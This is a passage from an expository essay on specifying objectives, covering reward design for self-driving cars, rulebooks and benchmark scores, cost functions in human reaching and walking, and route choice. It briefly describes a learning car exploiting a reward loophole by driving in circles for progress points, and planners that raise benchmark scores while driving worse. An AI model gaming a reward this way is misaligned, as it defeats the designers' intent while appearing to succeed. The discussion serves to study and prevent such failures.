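Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Under even the strictest of the nine published functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable. Jaritz and colleagues wrote one of the nine for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some of the route lengths, but errors in those assumptions are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

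One reason to keep the penalty small is that a program that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if it loses 10 million points each time, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a competent driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The objective describes what people want from the car, so it should not depend on how well the car drives today.

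These tests belong to a list of eight "sanity checks". Another is for loopholes. If a trained car does something odd, the designer can compare the score of its path with the score of the same path without the odd behavior. If the odd version scores higher, the reward encourages that behavior, as when a car drives in circles to collect points for progress. The designer should also look for outcomes the function omits and for outcomes it counts twice. For example, a penalty for collisions and another for repair bills both penalize the same dent. The last two checks concern incomplete descriptions of the learning problem and tuning by trial and error.

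### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

When an objective is a weighted sum, enough saved minutes can outweigh a crash. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe an alternative that they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules, some of which rank above others. Each rule scores a path by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If safety ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort can make up for a worse breach of safety.

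Each rule measures how severe a violation is, because sometimes every available path is bad. If a rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has already broken the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, and perhaps multiplying it by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will at least slow down as much as possible.

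A rulebook can also leave some choices undecided. Suppose a stopped van blocks part of the lane. The car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line to leave more room. If "don't get stuck" ranks above both "stay in lane" and "keep clear of obstacles", but neither of those ranks above the other, then waiting is the worst choice and the rulebook doesn't rank the other two. Engineers have to add priorities until the planner has a complete order. In nuTonomy's tests, the planned path stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did.

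The order of priority among rules can decide which vehicle the car hits. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the best path swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, the best path stayed in lane and hit a vehicle travelling the wrong way, at a higher speed but without the car being at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not set such priorities, and that rules on safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate. Their production cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all of Massachusetts or Singapore would take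 about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so a rulebook that strictly ranks the probability of a collision first and progress last would keep the car parked forever. To get it moving, the designer has to ignore risks below some threshold. Setting the threshold means deciding how much risk a trip is worth, which is the same judgement that went into the crash penalty. Weights also return when two rules share a rank. For a lane change near a junction, Censi and colleagues added two violation scores using a constant they had chosen, and a different constant produced a different path.

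### How researchers score driving now

Regulators have tended to use simple counts. California, for instance, requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between *disengagements*, when the safety driver takes over or the self-driving mode switches off. But a nervous safety driver who takes over early worsens this figure while preventing collisions. Researchers long scored a planner by how far its path strayed from the path a human driver took in the same scene, which penalises good alternatives.

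NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, scores the consequences of a path instead. It simulates four seconds of driving in a recorded scene, while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives its original formula as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time from any collision, and C for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1. NC and DAC work somewhat like top-ranked rules, because a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The other three are combined using weights. Failing on time to collision lowers the score as much as making no progress, and failing on comfort lowers it as much as losing 40% of the progress. These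 weights reflect the designers' opinion of what a good drive is.

One way to check the formula is to score human drivers with it. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.8 out of 100 for the human drivers in the recordings. They got full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort. They lost nearly all their points on progress, where they scored 87.5. NAVSIM measures progress against a rule-based planner that has perfect information about the scene, and people who slow down because they are unsure of something fall behind it.

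In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) examined scenes where human drivers lost points under NAVSIM's extended score, which adds traffic lights, direction of travel, lane keeping and more detailed measures of comfort. Often the drivers had slowed down out of caution or moved over to pass a stopped vehicle. A car fails on lane keeping if it spends more than two seconds over half a metre from the centre of its lane, whatever the reason. The researchers collected pairs of paths from such scenes, and one of them chose the better path in each of 1,166 test pairs. The extended score agreed with this annotator 41.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had picked scenes where they expected the score to fail, so the result doesn't measure how well it works on ordinary roads, and they relied on a single annotator. A language-model judge that they trained on similar pairs reached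 76% agreement, but always choosing the human driver's path would have reached 78%.

The extended score does not penalise a path for breaking a rule that the human driver in the recording also broke. This lets a person's judgement override the formula, but only in scenes that a person has already driven through.

Waymo, a self-driving car company, uses human ratings to score driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that formulas like NAVSIM's fail in rare emergencies, because it is hard to compute a time to collision with a flock of birds, leaving the road may be the right thing to do, and comfort hardly matters when a scooter is falling in front of the car. In each difficult scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.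 Raters can deduct more when several faults combine, but otherwise two of the 1-point faults lose as many points as one safety fault.

A planner's path earns a rated path's full rating if it stays within a set tolerance of that path, which at higher speeds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. Outside the tolerance, the mark falls tenfold for each further multiple of it. The final score is the best result from the three rated paths, averaged over two moments, with a minimum of 4. Human judgement therefore enters the score directly, but only near the three rated paths in each scene. A path unlike any of them gets a 4, whether it is a clever manoeuvre that nobody proposed or a turn into oncoming traffic. Because of the minimum, a path that closely follows one the raters marked 1 can also get a 4.

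Researchers also train planners to raise these scores, so anything a score leaves out matters more. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of paths with nearly the same progress, safety margins and comfort. In each pair, one path followed its lane properly and the other went against the direction of traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The original NAVSIM scores differed by about 0.00002, because the formula gives direction no weight. The extended score fixes this by multiplying the rest of the score by a direction factor, but its designers could add that only after they noticed the omission. Comfort is also a weak test, because it is pass or fail and planners failed it in only 0.14% of cases. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed one planner's wobbly paths, they removed at least 70% of the wobble but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

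The results also depended on how the simulated car carried out its plans. Of five planners optimised for scores of this kind, three did better than their unoptimised versions when a controller turned each plan into realistic motion, but worse when the simulator moved the car exactly along the plan. The other two improved in both cases. Over 288 scenes, training a planner called Qwen-Drive reduced the number of times the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 without it. A higher score can therefore mean better driving, but someone has to check this under more than one set of conditions.

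Another approach skips the list of attributes and scores a simulated driver on how much it resembles real ones. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, examined a Waymo benchmark that scores simulated road users this way. Half the score depends on matching the recorded drivers' collisions and departures from the road. But in a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% went off the road, and nearly all of these were probably labelling errors. Cornelisse scored an exact copy of the human driving with every such event removed. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The benchmark's designers present it as a test of how realistic simulated traffic is, not of software for driving real cars, but the result shows how a score based on resemblance can penalise better driving.

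### Trial and error, and its proposed replacements

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of attributes, trained a car on it, watched the result, and changed the weights or attributes until they were satisfied. Much of the designer's intent enters through these changes, because the designer recognizes bad driving when they see it and keeps adjusting the reward until it stops. The finished function contains the changes but not the judgement behind them.

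Tuning the reward's weights by trial and error may produce a car that drives well in testing. But the designer has fitted the weights to one learning program, one length of training and one set of roads, and the weights may fail with others. Comparing several programs with this reward also favors the one it was fitted to. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for adjusting hints, which are part of the training method, and for cases where watching the car changes the designer's mind about what a good drive is.

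In a follow-up, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues attribute bad rewards to overfitting and invalid task specifications. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) says that even experienced practitioners have these troubles and proposes a more orderly procedure. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until only basic ones remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then picks a measurement for each objective and maps which measurements affect which others. An algorithm selects the least demanding set of measurements that accounts for the rest, and the weights come from a person's choices between imagined drives.

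The procedure depends on how well the measurements capture the objective. For "minimize collisions", Shi and Knox give the example of measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). But a car that knocks down a pedestrian at low speed barely slows, while a car that brakes hard to save the pedestrian does badly on both measures. The algorithm can find a set of measurements that is easy to collect, but it assumes they represent what the designer meant. It also allows an easily measured cause to replace an outcome that is harder to measure. If speed is easier to measure than injuries, for example, the reward may end up discouraging speed, which only hints at how to avoid injuries.

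Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, hand much of this work to language models. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they propose features and write the code to measure them. The weights again come from choices between imagined paths. The researchers tested the method on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and highway driving. It came closer to the intended reward than a language model that wrote the whole function itself. That model often did no better with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward than with none. But the stakeholders in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers could measure success because they already had the intended reward in mathematical form, which a designer starting from what a person wants does not have.

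## What the body minimises when it reaches or walks

People who cannot say what makes a drive good can still pick up a cup without thinking, and the hand takes much the same route each time. Many movement scientists explain this by supposing that the nervous system minimises some quantity. If they are right, every body already contains a working path objective that researchers could identify. They have proposed candidates since at least the 1980s without settling on one, and some doubt that one exists. Even a firm answer would cover only part of a person's intent, because it would explain how the hand travels to the cup but not why the person wants it.

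### Too many ways to reach a cup

The human arm has seven independent rotations between shoulder and wrist, but a point in space has only three coordinates, so the fingertip can rest on the same point with the arm in many postures. The hand can also take any route to that point and speed up or slow down anywhere along it. Several muscles cross each joint, so different combinations of muscle force can produce the same motion. Researchers call this surplus of options *redundancy*. Despite it, most people move a hand from one point on a table to another in a nearly straight line, and their speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve.

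On the optimal control account, the nervous system picks the cheapest of all the paths that reach the target. These are the main candidates for the cost, most of which Wochner, Driess and colleagues (2020), in *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, set out side by side:

| Cost | Formula | What makes a reach expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Hand jerk | $\int_0^T (\dddot{x}^2 + \dddot{z}^2)\,dt$ | Sudden changes in the hand's acceleration |
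| Torque change | $\int_0^T \sum_i \dot{\tau}_i^2\,dt$ | Sudden changes in the turning force at a joint |
| Mechanical energy | $\int_0^T \sum_i \lvert \dot{\theta}_i\,\tau_i \rvert\,dt$ | Work at the joints, including braking |
| Endpoint variance | $\operatorname{Var}[\,p(T)\,]$ | Scatter in where the hand ends up |
| Effort plus accuracy | $\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,q\,\lVert p(T)-p^*\rVert^2 + r\int_0^T \lVert u\rVert^2\,dt\,\bigr]$ | Missing the target, and large motor commands |

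Here $T$ is the duration of the reach, $x$ and $z$ give the hand's position, $p(T)$ is where the hand ends up and $p^*$ is the target. Joint $i$ has angle $\theta_i$ and torque $\tau_i$, and $u$ is the motor command. Each dot marks a time derivative, and $q$ and $r$ are the weights on accuracy and effort.

Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed in 1998 that the body minimises endpoint variance, the spread in where the hand lands, because the noise in a motor command grows with its size. Abrupt movements need large commands, which make the hand's final position more variable, so somebody who only wants to land on the target ends up moving smoothly. Assila, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* that minimising this variance is equivalent to minimising effort if the noise grows this way. In that case, nobody could tell from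 watching a reach which of the two the body was minimising.

In 2002, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan suggested that the body minimises a combination of effort and error, using feedback to control movement. Solving this minimisation problem gives a policy instead of a single path. If somebody knocks a person's elbow halfway through a reach, the hand moves to the target from its new position without returning to its original path. Because corrections take effort, the policy corrects only errors that would affect the result.

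### A 30-centimetre reach

Suppose a hand moves 30 cm in a straight line in 0.6 seconds, starting and ending at rest. Its average speed is 0.5 m/s whatever it minimises, but its top speed depends on the cost. If $D$ is the distance and $s = t/T$ is the fraction of the time that has passed, the path with the least squared jerk is

$$x(t) = D\,(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5),$$

provided that the hand also starts and ends with no acceleration. Its speed is $30\,(D/T)\,s^2(1-s)^2$, which peaks halfway through at 1.875 times the average, or about 0.94 m/s. Minimising squared acceleration instead gives

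$$x(t) = D\,(3s^2 - 2s^3),$$

which peaks at 1.5 times the average, or 0.75 m/s. This version also starts with a jolt, since the acceleration jumps from zero to 5 m/s² in the first instant.

Motion-capture cameras can easily tell a peak speed of 0.94 m/s from one of 0.75 m/s. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, recorded reaches with a ratio of peak to average speed between 1.8 and 2.1, which would be a peak of 0.90 to 1.05 m/s here. This counts against the idea that people minimise only the hand's acceleration. It doesn't single out jerk, though, because minimising the rate at which jerk changes predicts a ratio of 2.19 and a peak of 1.09 m/s, and part of the measured range lies between the two predictions. All three formulas also put the peak exactly halfway through the reach, at 0.30 seconds, but the people recorded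 spent only 42% of the time speeding up, which would put it at 0.25 seconds.

Minimising jerk alone can't determine how long a reach should take. For a reach of distance $D$ and duration $T$, the lowest possible integral of squared jerk is $720\,D^2/T^5$, so doubling the duration divides it by 32, and it keeps falling as the reach gets slower. Researchers therefore have to set the duration themselves or add a penalty for time, and they also have to specify the target. In all these models, the researcher writes down what the person is trying to do as a condition, and the minimised quantity only selects among the movements that meet it.

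The shape of an ordinary point-to-point reach reveals little about which cost the body minimises. When Wochner and colleagues simulated such a reach under the candidate costs, almost all of them produced a straight path and a bell-shaped speed curve, so almost all can fit the same data well.

### Reaching for a bar

Berret and colleagues designed a task for which the candidates predict different reaches. They asked 20 people to look at a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, close their eyes and quickly touch any point on it with a fingertip. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for 2,000 reaches in all. The task gave people no reason to prefer one height to another, but most kept returning to the same region, which depended on where the arm had started. Their fingertip positions varied about three times as much up and down the bar, where precision was unnecessary, as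 in depth, where it mattered.

The researchers then used inverse optimal control (inverse reinforcement learning) to find the cost that best explained the reaches. They took eight costs from earlier work and assumed that people minimise a weighted sum of them,

$$C = w_1 C_1 + w_2 C_2 + \dots + w_8 C_8.$$

For each trial set of weights, a computer found the optimal path for a simulated two-joint arm, measured how far that path lay from the person's average path, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Fitting all 20 people meant solving about 10,000 of these problems.

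The procedure needs a way to measure the distance between two paths, and Berret and colleagues call the choice of measure an open question in motor control. They relied mainly on errors in hand position and path curvature, and checked the results with a second measure that gave less weight to features that people varied between trials. So even researchers studying what people minimise must first decide which differences between paths matter.

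For 15 of the 20 people, the best fit was essentially a mixture of mechanical energy and joint smoothness, where smoothness meant low squared acceleration of the joints. On average across all 20, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%, while torque change and effort contributed almost nothing. The researchers also fixed one energy-and-smoothness mixture for everybody and compared it with each single cost. The mixture came closest to the recorded paths overall, but joint smoothness alone was better at predicting where people would touch the bar. It was accurate to within about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy alone. The mixture was best at predicting the shape of the path. From two of the postures, people's hands followed a slightly arched path. Smoothness alone predicted a path that sagged, energy alone predicted too much arch, and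 the mixture fell in between.

A result halfway between two wrong predictions could mean that the nervous system balances two costs, or that two poor models happen to err in opposite directions. Berret and colleagues concede that a theory which may combine any costs for any task "could be unfalsifiable". They argue that these two costs make biological sense, since energy is scarce and jerky movement can injure joints, and that both appeared in a task with few outside constraints. Two participants did not fit the pattern. They touched the bar at widely scattered points, which wastes energy, and their fitted costs contained no energy term.

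### How the cost depends on the model of the body

Wochner and colleagues repeated the bar task in simulation with a more realistic arm. Berret's simulated arm had a motor at each joint, while theirs had six muscles, each with its own elasticity and delay between stimulation and force. They simulated reaches from a single starting posture and compared them with recordings of 17 people. Energy plus jerk again gave the best path of the costs they first tried, but the hand's speed peaked too early and too low, even when they limited the movement to one second. The speed curve became properly bell-shaped when they added a cost for stimulating the muscles, which is a type of effort cost. Effort had contributed almost nothing in Berret's analysis. Both studies used recordings of the same people, so the difference came from the simulated arm.

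Sharif Razavian, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback*, found that a better model of the arm can make the choice between minimising effort and minimising jerk almost irrelevant. Eleven people used a robotic handle to carry a virtual cup 32.5 cm with a ball rolling inside it, a simplified version of carrying coffee. In many trials the robot pushed back with 20 newtons for 20 milliseconds. The researchers simulated the task with a feedback controller that minimised either effort or jerk. When their model left out the arm's natural springiness and damping, the two versions moved quite differently. With the ball rolling, minimising effort produced a speed curve with two peaks, while minimising jerk produced one. Once the researchers added a simple spring and damper, the two versions moved in much the same way and fitted the human data about equally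 well.

The spring and damper also explained the cup's response to an unexpected push, which no cost function could. The cup's acceleration peaked within 5 milliseconds of the push, but even the fastest stretch reflex in the arm takes at least 20, so the response must have come from the arm's mechanics rather than from a decision.

Sharif Razavian and colleagues estimated the arm's properties by fitting each version of the model to each person's movements. Average damping was 9.3 N·s/m under minimum effort and 18 N·s/m under minimum jerk. This difference in the fitted damping could compensate for the difference between the cost functions, which complicates the comparison. An independent measurement of damping might distinguish the two versions, but published values range from 10 to 50 N·s/m.

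### A shared cost with changing weights

In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used Berret's recordings to argue that one cost can predict how everybody reaches. They analysed 15 people in the same five postures, using seven cost terms, including energy, joint acceleration and torque change. Their main innovation was to let the weights change during the movement, with a new set of seven for every two time steps. The algorithm gives a path with total cost $C$ a probability proportional to $e^{-C}$, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded reaches more probable than the alternatives it generates.

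They fitted this cost separately for each person and posture, then for each person, and finally for everyone together. The separate fits missed the recorded joint angles by 9.6° on average, against 15.4° for fixed weights from the older method. They report an error of 11.17° for the shared cost, a reduction of 27.65%, and present this as evidence that a single principle governs reaching.

The headline figure looks miscopied. The overall prediction errors for the shared cost are 11.99° at the shoulder, 10.36° at the elbow and 11.17° on average. The same three numbers appear as the overall result for the person-by-person costs and as the result for the fifth posture alone in the separate fits. Averaging the shared cost's own results for the five postures gives about 12.5°, roughly 19% below the baseline. The improvement is also uneven. The error fell by about half for the first posture, from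 16.2° to 7.8°, but by only 4% to 11% for the second, third and fifth. In the second posture, the shared cost predicted the shoulder angle less well than the baseline did.

Some of the remaining improvement may come from refitting the weights rather than letting them vary. In an earlier paper, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same team trained the method on one person, with separate weights for each posture. Even with weights fixed throughout the movement, the error was 10.4°. Dividing the movement into eight sections with their own weights reduced it to 5.6°. On a second person, whose reaches were not used in training, the errors were 11.5° with fixed weights, 7.9° with six sections and 8.2° with eight. Varying the weights therefore helped, but using eight sections instead of six improved the fit to the first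 person without improving predictions for the second. These results are only suggestive because they come from two people.

The 2026 cost is far more flexible than that. Berret and colleagues recorded 100 positions a second, so a 0.7-second reach would give 140 measured joint angles, while the cost fitted to it would have 35 sections and 245 weights. A cost with more adjustable numbers than the movement has measurements comes close to Shah's function, which awards a point for each step an agent actually takes. The shared version is harder to dismiss because the same weights had to fit 15 people and five postures. In all three kinds of fit, the weight on joint acceleration was high at the start and end of the reach and lower in the middle, as one would expect if people take care over starting and stopping.

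But the shared cost was trained on data from every person and every posture, so its results don't show how well it would predict a new person, a new starting posture or a slower reach. It would have to predict such cases to explain how people reach rather than only describe it. Mehrdad and colleagues call their work intent inference, but they give the model the position of the bar as a fixed requirement. The weights therefore describe how people reach for the bar once a researcher has stated that they want to touch it.

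The two analyses of the bar task also disagree about energy. Berret and colleagues made it the largest part of the cost, while Mehrdad and colleagues found that joint acceleration dominates and energy matters little. Mehrdad's team suggest that the errors in the earlier fit were so large that many different mixtures would have fitted equally badly. The criticism is fair, but their own shared cost misses by 18° in the third posture. Their list of seven terms leaves out hand jerk and joint jerk, so any preference for smoothness could only appear as low acceleration or low torque change.

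### Checking the method against known answers

Researchers can't directly measure the true weights in a person, so they test inverse optimal control on simulated movements whose cost function they have chosen. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, simulated a 1.2-second reach by a two-joint arm with known weights on five cost terms. They added random errors to the joint angles, at levels from 0.1° to 10°, and tried to recover both the original path and the weights.

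Their method recovered the path well, with a median error of 2.4°, and the error grew steadily with the noise. The weights were less reliable, and at some noise levels they were wrong even though the path matched. The researchers attribute this to overlapping costs. Low joint velocity and low joint jerk, for example, favour similar movements, so the method can shift weight from one to the other with hardly any effect on the path. They fitted only one path at a time and expect that using several would help. But the test was favourable because the five costs on the list were exactly the ones that had generated the movement, whereas with real people nobody knows whether the right cost is on the list.

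An older and much faster method checks how closely a recorded path satisfies the mathematical conditions for being optimal. According to Bečanović and colleagues, other researchers found large errors in both the weights and the paths it produced with only 0.1° of noise. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* that measurements of a walking person's hip can be several degrees off. The method's results on human movement therefore deserve little trust unless someone has generated a new path from the recovered weights and compared it with the recording.

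The 2022 paper also offers a way to reject a whole list of costs. It measures how far a recorded movement lies from the nearest path that would be optimal under some weighting of the list. If that distance is large, no choice of weights can make the list fit the movement, and the researcher needs different costs. A small distance is much weaker evidence in the list's favour, because a long enough list will have an optimal path near almost any movement. Letting the weights change every few hundredths of a second has the same effect as lengthening the list.

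### Energy and walking

The best evidence that people minimise something comes from walking. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (Rebula, Schaal and colleagues, 2021) summarises experiments in which people used more energy when they changed their preferred step width, step length or arm swing. On its own, this shows only that people's ordinary way of walking uses less energy than the alternatives tested. Evolution or years of practice could have made it a habit, even if the nervous system now takes no account of energy.

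In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost During Walking* (2015), Jessica Selinger and colleagues tested whether people minimise energy use by changing which step rate required the least energy. They fitted people with a light exoskeleton that resisted knee movement by an amount that depended on step rate, so the wearer's usual rate was no longer optimal. Once people had experienced a range of step rates, they moved towards the new optimum within minutes, even though it saved them only a few per cent of their energy. If they had been walking from fixed habit, they would have kept their usual rate. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to recorded movements, because the researchers changed the energy each step rate required and people changed how they walked in response.

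"Minimise energy" is still an incomplete objective. Suppose that walking at speed $v$ burns energy at a rate of $a + bv^2$, where $a$ is the rate needed just to be up and moving. Someone who wants to burn as little as possible per minute should barely move. To burn as little as possible per metre, they have to minimise $a/v + bv$, so they should walk at $v = \sqrt{a/b}$. Someone who is late should walk faster than that. This choice doesn't arise on a treadmill when the experimenter sets the speed, but outside the laboratory it depends on where the person is going and why. Energy isn't the only bodily cost either. Rebula and colleagues mention research which found that people landing from a jump take account of both mechanical energy and the force of the impact.

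### Whether the body minimises anything

Aymar de Rugy, Gerald Loeb and Timothy Carroll reported the opposite kind of result in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012). They recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles and used it to drive a simulated wrist, which moved a cursor in real time. Then they altered the simulation so that one muscle no longer produced any force. An optimal controller would stop using the disabled muscle and rely on the others. People instead increased the activity of all their muscles together, including the disabled one, in the same pattern as before. They did much the same when the simulation made one muscle unusually noisy, although relying on it less would have made them more accurate.

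In *Optimal Isn't Good Enough*, published the same year, Loeb argued that the brain has no need to compute optimal movements. He proposed that people find workable patterns by trial and error, store and reuse them, and stop searching once a pattern works. Two people may therefore settle on different solutions to the same problem, neither of which need be the best by any measure. If so, fitting an objective function to their movements will always return some weights, but those weights won't correspond to anything the person is trying to minimise.

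One reply from supporters of optimality is that optimisation may happen slowly. Wochner and colleagues describe the usual hypothesis as holding that evolution, learning and adaptation all shape the strategy. On that view, the habitual wrist pattern was optimised for an intact wrist, and a session in the laboratory may be too short to undo it. The walking results make this more plausible, since Selinger's participants generally needed to experience other step rates before they found the one that used less energy. But the reply weakens the theory's predictions unless somebody can say in advance which habits will change within minutes and which will take years.

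Another reply is that the theory needs only near-optimal behaviour. When Berret and colleagues mapped the cost of touching each part of the bar, they found long stretches where the cost stayed within 10% of the minimum. They suggest that people may aim to keep the cost below a threshold instead of minimising it. This is close to Loeb's view, but experiments can test one difference. If people are keeping a cost below a threshold, they should switch to a lower-cost movement when the cost of their usual one rises high enough. Selinger's walkers did this and de Rugy's participants did not, so the answer may differ between choosing a gait and sharing work among muscles.

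A rival explanation does without costs entirely. The *kinematic theory* of rapid movement, which Assila and colleagues examine, attributes the bell-shaped speed curve to the way a command passes through a long chain of nerves and muscles. If each stage adds a delay in proportion to the delay already built up, the hand's speed approaches a lognormal curve,

$$v(t) = \frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,(t-t_0)}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ln(t-t_0)-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

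where $t_0$ is the time of the command, $\mu$ sets the overall delay and $\sigma$ sets how lopsided the curve is. This curve rises faster than it falls, as real ones do, and nothing in the derivation is minimised by anyone.

Assila and colleagues tried to reproduce the lognormal curve with a cost function built from speed, jerk and time. They recorded one person making 29 fast arm extensions and measured each model's distance from the data. The distance was 4.25 for the lognormal curve, 3.50 for their cost function applied to the joints, and 6.57 for the same function applied to the hand. The two accounts thus fit about equally well, but this supports optimality less than it may seem, because the researchers designed the cost function to produce a lopsided curve by penalising movement more the later it happens. The penalty is almost zero at the start, so the simulated arm sets off unrealistically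 fast.

In *What Is Optimal about Motor Control?* (2011), the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that a prior belief about how a movement will go, rather than a cost function, selects its path. On his account, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like, and reflexes then move the arm to make the prediction come true. As a claim about the nervous system, this differs from optimal control because the signals travelling down the spinal cord would carry predicted sensations instead of commands to the muscles.

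Friston's version differs much less as a way of scoring paths. Mehrdad's algorithm already turns a cost into a probability with $P(\tau) \propto e^{-C(\tau)}$, and any expectation $P$ can be turned back into a cost, $C(\tau) = -\log P(\tau)$, which is lowest for the most expected path. Recordings of paths alone therefore cannot show whether a person has a cost or an expectation. That would take evidence about the signals themselves. Adopting Friston's version would not save a designer any work either, since somebody would still have to specify which paths the person expects.

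## How people choose routes, and whether they can say why

GPS recordings show that people regularly depart from both the shortest and the quickest route, even though distance and travel time are the most obvious things they might minimise. The reasons they give don't always fit the routes they take. Route choice should still be easier to study than reaching for a bar, because a street network offers a limited number of sensible routes, researchers can measure the length of each one, and travellers have time to think before they set off.

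### How often drivers take the quickest route

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS receivers in the cars of Minneapolis–St Paul residents for up to 13 weeks and calculated the quickest routes from travel times recorded by the same cars. About 34% of all trips followed the quickest route exactly, compared with 13.5% of commutes, which tend to be longer. Allowing routes to differ from the quickest by up to 10% raised these figures only to 40% and 21.7%. Many of the matches were short trips with one sensible route. Among trips whose two ends were about 20 miles apart, only about one in twenty followed the quickest route.

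The drivers usually lost little time. On about half of all trips, the chosen route took less than 30 seconds longer than the quickest one, and on almost 90% it took less than five minutes longer. Few people would notice 30 seconds, so many of these drivers may have wanted a route that was good enough. But about 30% of commutes took at least 20% longer than necessary. Some of those drivers may have dropped off a child or stopped for coffee without the GPS record showing it.

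Taxi drivers don't always take the quickest route either. Zhu and Levinson describe a study by Morikawa and colleagues of 1,500 taxis in Nagoya, Japan, in which a high share of trips to the airport took a slower route. Some drivers used a toll road even when the free alternatives were quicker. A metered fare gives some taxi drivers a reason to go further than necessary, so private motorists might behave differently. Routing programs also struggle to predict walks. *Assessing the accuracy of routing engines in replicating children’s walking routes* (2026) compared the routes predicted by three programs with the GPS tracks of 233 Scottish children walking to school. On average, the predicted routes overlapped with the real ones by 63% to 68%.

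Travellers might still be trying to minimise time but misjudging it. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) presents a model that estimates how long each driver thinks each road takes. In one example, the quickest route takes 11.5 minutes, but the model estimates that the driver thinks it takes 25.9 minutes and that the route they chose takes 17.7.

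The model infers these beliefs from the drivers' routes. As with Shah's function, anyone who can choose a time for every road can make any route without loops the quickest. It would also be a remarkable mistake to believe that an 11.5-minute drive takes 25.9 minutes. The driver may know how long the road takes and dislike something else about it.

### Different streets out and back

Data on walkers provide stronger evidence that misjudged distances don't fully explain people's route choices. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, used a year of phone-app recordings of more than 550,000 walks by 14,380 pedestrians in Boston and San Francisco. They excluded straight walks, very short walks, and walks more than 80% longer than the shortest route, which were probably for exercise or sightseeing. This left 354,720 walks by 12,251 people, averaging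 about 860 metres. People's routes were consistently longer than the shortest available. The percentage difference grew with the distance between start and destination, but only slightly beyond about 1 km.

Suppose that a walker wants the shortest route but misjudges the length of each street. If street $i$ has length $l_i$, the walker's estimate is

$$c(l_i) = e^{\mathcal{N}(\log l_i,\ \sigma)},$$

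which is the true length multiplied by a random error whose typical size depends on $\sigma$. The walker adds up the estimates and takes the route with the lowest total. Longer walks involve more streets and more errors, so this model can explain why people stray further from the shortest route on longer walks.

It can't explain why people favour one route on the way out and another on the way back. A street is equally long in both directions, so a route has the same total length either way. The errors may send a walker along different streets on different days, but if 70% of people take a certain route from the station to the library, about 70% should take the same route back. The same holds for any measure that adds up fixed amounts for each street, such as a penalty for noise.

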